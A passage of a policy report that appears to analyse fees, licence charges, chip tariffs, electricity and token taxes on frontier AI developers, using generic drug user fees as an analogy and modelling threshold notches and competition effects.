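The United States has charged makers of generic drugs fixed annual fees under the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments of 2012. The fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves generic drugs and inspects the factories that make them. Under the original rules, the annual fee varied by kind of factory but not by how much a factory produced.

*Economic Impacts of the Generic Drug User Fee Act Fee Structure* (2017) compares these rules with the FDA's fees for other human drugs. The generic programme had no exemption for small businesses or first-time applicants, and it charged factories from the time a company applied for approval, before it could sell anything. Small firms complained that this was too expensive, according to Pink Sheet's *Generic User Fees Might Get Brand-Style Exemptions*. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would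 have created waivers, but the FDA said it would probably oppose them because they would complicate the system and raise other firms' fees.

*The Generic Drug User Fee Amendments* (Berndt, Conti and Murphy, 2018) uses FDA data to count the industry's factories. Between 2013 and 2017, the number making active ingredients and the number making finished drugs each fell by about 10 to 11 percent. This is consistent with the fee discouraging participation, but there was no comparison group of factories exempt from the fee. The fee also gives a company with two half-empty factories a reason to close one, so the number of companies may have fallen less than the number of factories.

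The evidence that small companies left is weaker still. In 2017 a very large share of the companies holding approvals had fewer than five drugs each, while a few had hundreds or thousands. Small firms were still in the industry after five years of flat fees, though some may have left and others may never have entered. Berndt and colleagues also found that production was largely foreign in 2017, more so than in 2013, but their counts can't show whether the fees contributed to this.

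In October 2017 the government added an annual fee that depends on how many approved applications a company holds. A company with 20 or more pays the full amount, one with 6 to 19 pays 40 percent, and one with 5 or fewer pays 10 percent. Since then, factories have owed their own annual fee only once a drug they make has been approved.

The change made the fees easier on small companies, but it also created notches, or sudden jumps in what a company owes. If the full fee were $1 million, a company with five approvals would owe $100,000, and a sixth approval would raise its bill to $400,000. The company might decide that the sixth drug was not worth selling. The largest companies would still pay the least per drug, since a company with 500 approvals would owe $2,000 for each. AI rules that apply only above a set amount of compute could create similar jumps.

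A flat AI licence fee would also be hard on new developers if they had to pay before they had anything to sell. In generic drugs, the political response was to charge by size, which made the fee somewhat more like a tax on intensity. A government that started with a flat AI licence fee could face the same pressure, and each concession to small developers would weaken the fee's effect on entry.

Losing a company affects the public differently in the two industries. Patients may face shortages if too few companies make a generic drug, and several professional associations supported fee waivers for this reason. When a frontier AI developer leaves, its customers can usually switch to another, and the fee may be intended to reduce the number of rivals. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so one departure could change the race far more than one factory closure changes the drug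 market, which has many factories.

The factory counts also don't measure how careful the remaining manufacturers were. The FDA sets quality standards and inspects factories, so a fee can improve safety by paying for inspectors even if it doesn't change how companies compete. A licence fee on AI developers could do the same if the government spent the money on testing and oversight.

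## Fees and compute charges on AI developers today

New York is about to charge AI developers for overseeing them. Under the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a share of the law's administrative costs. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

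The charge resembles a licence fee because a developer owes it for taking part. Developers pay in "pro rata shares", but the clause doesn't define what the shares are proportional to. Equal shares would make it a fixed fee, while shares based on revenue would make it a very small tax on sales. Either way, the state collects only what oversight costs, so when one developer leaves, the others pay more.

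Registration opened on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The costs to be shared are probably small. The office responsible for the law hired its first full-time employee, a deputy director, in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

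If the office eventually costs $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $2 million on compute and infrastructure in about half an hour. The penalty for not paying is also small, at $1,000 a day plus the amount owed, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

A charge of this size won't keep anyone out of the race. It could still improve safety by paying for staff to read the incident reports and quarterly risk assessments that the law requires.

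The White House accord of September 2026 sets neither a fee nor a speed limit.

### The tariff on AI chips

The closest thing to a compute tax in the United States is a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips, in force since 15 January 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exempt uses, including research, startups and US data centres.

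The tariff falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, citing Reuters, reports that chips made in Taiwan for Chinese customers must first go to the United States for testing, and the tariff applies when they arrive. Engadget's *Trump administration imposes a 25 percent tariff on high-end chips* quotes President Trump describing the result as "making 25 percent on the sale of those chips, basically".

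For Chinese developers, the tariff is a charge on intensity, but it differs from a tax on training compute. A buyer pays it once for each chip, so the tariff gives the buyer no reason to run the chip less afterwards. The buyer also pays the same whether it uses the chip for training or to serve customers. If Nvidia lowers its price to keep the sale, the buyer may not bear the whole tariff.

American developers don't pay this charge on chips for their US data centres, which gives them a relative discount. It looks like the modest kind that can make a disaster more likely in Jensen and colleagues' model, although limits on which chips China can buy at all may matter more.

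The US government may extend the tariff. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reported that importers paid almost no tariff on $143.2 billion of computer processing units brought into the country in the first half of 2026. A 25 percent tariff on those imports would have raised about $36 billion if importers had bought the same amount.

The Commerce Department's review of the data centre exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August, according to Stan. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that the commerce secretary plans a broad chip tariff that would exempt companies committing to manufacture in the United States. Separate tariffs on countries with excess manufacturing capacity do not cover semiconductors or IT equipment, according to 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은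 비(非)232조 품목으로*.

The most detailed estimate of a wider tariff's effects comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that opposes such a tariff. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6 percent tax on building data centres and would put about $900 billion of planned US investment from 2027 to 2031 at risk.

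In the earlier Tullock contests, a 15.6 percent rise in the price of compute would cut total compute by 13.5 percent without changing the number of developers or their safety shares. The real effect on compute would be smaller at first, because the tariff would not apply to existing data centres. The effect on the worldwide race would be smaller still if developers built abroad. CCIA's June estimate of investment at risk included data centres that companies would build elsewhere, as well as those they would delay or cancel.

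### Taxes on electricity, tokens and shares

Governments can also tax electricity. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Such a tax would have to be high to slow a developer much. If an AI chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts and power costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up about 10 cents of the price of a $2 GPU-hour. A tax that doubled the price of power would therefore have about the same effect as the 10-cent compute tax in the report's first example.

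A utility charge in Ohio could weaken AI developers' incentive to slow down. Large data centres there must pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted electricity capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The rule protects other customers from paying for unused power lines. But a developer that cut its use from 100 to 50 percent of the contracted amount would still pay for 85 percent, so slowing down would save it little.

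Several US proposals would raise money from AI companies for workers or the public. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax, with attention to data centres' energy use.

A tax paid in shares should have little effect on either margin. If the government owned 10 percent of a developer, it would receive 10 percent of the gain from the next chip and bear 10 percent of the cost, so any chip worth buying before the tax would still be worth buying. Taking 10 percent of the prize, by contrast, would reduce the developer's gain but not its cost.

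A token tax would instead apply to customers' use of AI. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process, and developers often charge by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage surcharge at the point of sale, with an exemption for business customers that use AI to make other products. The tax is meant to protect government revenue and living standards, keep governments responsive to citizens and reduce global inequality, but not to prevent accidents.

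A token tax could speed up the race, because developers can use the same chips to serve customers or to do research. Suppose a GPU-hour earns $3.00 from customers and would be worth $2.90 to the developer if used for research. After a 10 percent token tax, serving customers earns only $2.70 an hour, and the developer may switch the chips to research. It won't switch if more than about two thirds of the $2.90 comes from future token sales, because the tax would reduce that income too. The switch is therefore more likely when a developer's main reward for leading the race is something other than selling tokens.

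### The case against taxing compute

Irwin and colleagues also consider a tax on FLOPs. They rate it and a token tax as equally easy to audit, but they rate the risk of discouraging innovation as high for the FLOP tax and low for the token tax. They want to tax only finished AI services so that the tax doesn't distort how companies develop AI.

This is a good reason not to use a compute tax to raise revenue, but a weaker objection if the government wants developers to train less. In that case, the argument for the tax depends on whether the slowdown prevents enough harm to justify the loss of useful research.

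Location is a more serious problem. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes. A token tax depends on where the customer is, so moving the data centre doesn't avoid it. But a training run has no such customer, and a government may struggle to tax one that a foreign company carries out abroad.

Compute use may be easier to measure. Irwin and colleagues say that cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use and whether a job involves training or serving users. A government could use those records to exempt compute that serves users from a tax. But a developer that owns its data centres would be reporting on itself, so the government would need its own inspectors or meters.

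CCIA argues that the chips and servers AI needs are already scarce, so a tariff would only raise costs and slow construction. But scarcity may limit both effects. Suppose chipmakers can produce only a fixed number of chips this year, and buyers worldwide will take them all at any price up to $40,000 each. If every country charged a 25 percent tariff, buyers would still pay $40,000, and the seller would keep $32,000. Developers would get the same number of chips and race as hard as before. The tariff would reduce compute only later, if lower profits led chipmakers to expand more slowly. If only one country charged the tariff, sellers could send more chips to other countries.

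A compute tax also has a political advantage over a licensing law. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass tax legislation by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need a larger Senate majority to overcome a filibuster.

### How large the charges are

These charges can be compared with a large developer's costs. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. The cost of final training runs is harder to establish, but Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on them in 2024, and the figure is probably higher now.

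The table applies each charge to a developer that spends $40 billion a year on compute in the United States. The New York figure assumes the $10 million budget used above, and the figure for a wider chip tariff assumes that all the developer's compute becomes 15.6 percent more expensive.

| Charge | Annual bill | Share of compute spending | Plausible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York assessment | $2 million | 0.005% | None on entry or intensity |
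| Chip tariff as it stands | $0 | 0% | None on this developer, lower intensity for Chinese buyers |
| Flat licence fee of $130 million | $130 million | 0.3% | Could keep out small newcomers |
| Electricity tax that doubles the price of power | $2 billion | 5% | Slightly lower intensity |
| Chip tariff extended to US data centres | Up to $6.2 billion | Up to 15.6% | Lower intensity in the United States, little effect on entry |

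The New York assessment equals 0.4 percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on final runs, and the $130 million fee equals about a quarter of that spending. Based on the simulation, a fee would have to be at least $120 billion, or three years of this developer's compute spending, to remove one of three leading labs. No government charge described here is close to that size. The extended tariff is large enough to affect how much compute developers buy, but it isn't designed for safety.

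### What happens at a threshold

A fixed fee often applies only above some size, which creates a notch, or sudden jump in cost, at the threshold. Suppose a government charges $130 million for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. If an AI chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run at the threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million.

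Suppose also that the value of a training run grows with the square root of its size. A developer that trains at its most profitable size then makes a profit, before any fee, equal to its spending on compute. It can either pay the fee and train at that size or stop at the threshold and owe nothing.

| Preferred run, in multiples of 10²⁶ operations | Compute cost | Profit if it pays the fee | Profit if it stops at the threshold | Better choice |
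|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $168 million | $38 million | $167 million | Stop at the threshold |
| 3 | $420 million | $290 million | $345 million | Stop at the threshold |
| 5 | $700 million | $570 million | $486 million | Pay |
| 30 | $4,200 million | $4,070 million | $1,394 million | Pay |

Every developer that would have chosen a run between 1 and about 3.9 times the threshold stops at the threshold instead. The one that wanted 3 × 10²⁶ operations gives up two thirds of its compute. The fee therefore reduces intensity among developers near the threshold. The largest developer trains as much as before unless the fee makes it leave. A 10 percent compute tax would shrink every preferred run, including the largest, by 17 percent.

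A notch can reduce the number of serious rivals even if no developer closes, because developers that stop at the threshold may no longer be able to challenge the leaders.

A developer can also get around a threshold that counts only final training runs. Suppose it spends $1.5 billion a year on research compute, including $150 million on one final run. If that run is less than $10 million over the threshold, the developer could escape the fee by moving $10 million from it to experiments or synthetic data, without using less compute overall. If the fee instead applied to developers spending more than $1.4 billion in total, the developer would have to cut its spending by $100 million to escape it. New York's definition prevents one form of avoidance by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as part of the original run.

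A spending threshold has its own weaknesses. A developer that makes its own chips can report a lower cost than one that rents them. As compute gets cheaper, a limit in dollars also exempts larger and larger models, while a limit in operations covers developers with smaller and smaller budgets. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined the two by covering models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At the prices assumed here, a fall of about 30 percent in the cost of compute would have exempted some models above 10²⁶ operations.

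New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that spent at least $100 million on compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendment replaced that test with the $500 million revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A company is unlikely to turn away sales to stay below it and avoid a bill of a few million dollars. But a well-funded laboratory with no products and no affiliates with large revenues would owe nothing, even if it trained the world's most capable model.

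The chip tariff exemption, by contrast, favours larger data centres. CCIA says it covers only those above 100 megawatts and wants the government to remove that minimum. Suppose the wider tariff kept the same rule, and a data centre cost $40 million per megawatt before the tariff. A 90-megawatt site would cost $3.6 billion plus about $560 million in tariffs, or $4.16 billion. A 101-megawatt site would cost $4.04 billion with no tariff. The developer would save money by building the larger site, so a charge on compute could lead it to buy more compute.

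If developers respond to thresholds in this way, their training runs should bunch just below the thresholds. It is too early to look for this in New York, where the first assessments are only now coming due. Crossing 10²⁶ operations also does not trigger a payment there on its own. Bunching would also be hard to detect because there are few frontier developers, and they often keep the size of their training runs secret.

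Chipmakers provide clearer evidence. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022, Nvidia made the A800 for Chinese customers, a version of its A100 with connections between chips slow enough to meet the limits. The current tariff applies only to chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, which gives designers a similar reason to stay just outside those ranges.

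### A high fee also reduces competition

A licence fee large enough to ease the race would leave customers with fewer developers to choose from. Prices could rise, and a few companies could gain more control over an important technology. The companies that stayed might welcome this, since the two remaining labs in the simulation were better off even after paying the fee.

In the earlier market example, where developers could charge 12 − Q above their running costs, a fee of 4 per developer would reduce the number of developers from five to three. The amount they charge above running costs would rise from 2 to 3, and their combined profits would rise from 5 to 6. Customers would lose 9.5 in total. The government would collect 12, enough to compensate them, but customers would come out ahead only if it passed enough of that money on to them.

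There could also be more sellers of AI services than frontier developers, because a company that stayed out of frontier development could sell services built on smaller models or on a licensed developer's model. This would preserve some competition over price and quality, although companies that depended on a licensed developer would have to accept its terms. It would do less to limit the concentration of power, since the few frontier developers would still decide what the most capable systems could do and who could use them.

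A compute tax has the advantage here because it can slow developers without removing any, but an entry fee may be easier to apply to foreign rivals. The White House told Spangler that conflicting state laws would weaken America's ability to lead the global AI race, and a fee that only American companies paid could let foreign companies take their place. But New York's law covers models deployed or operated in the state as well as those developed there. A national licence fee on the same basis would apply to a foreign developer that wanted American customers, even if it trained its models abroad, but not to a foreign state project that had no need to sell in the United States.
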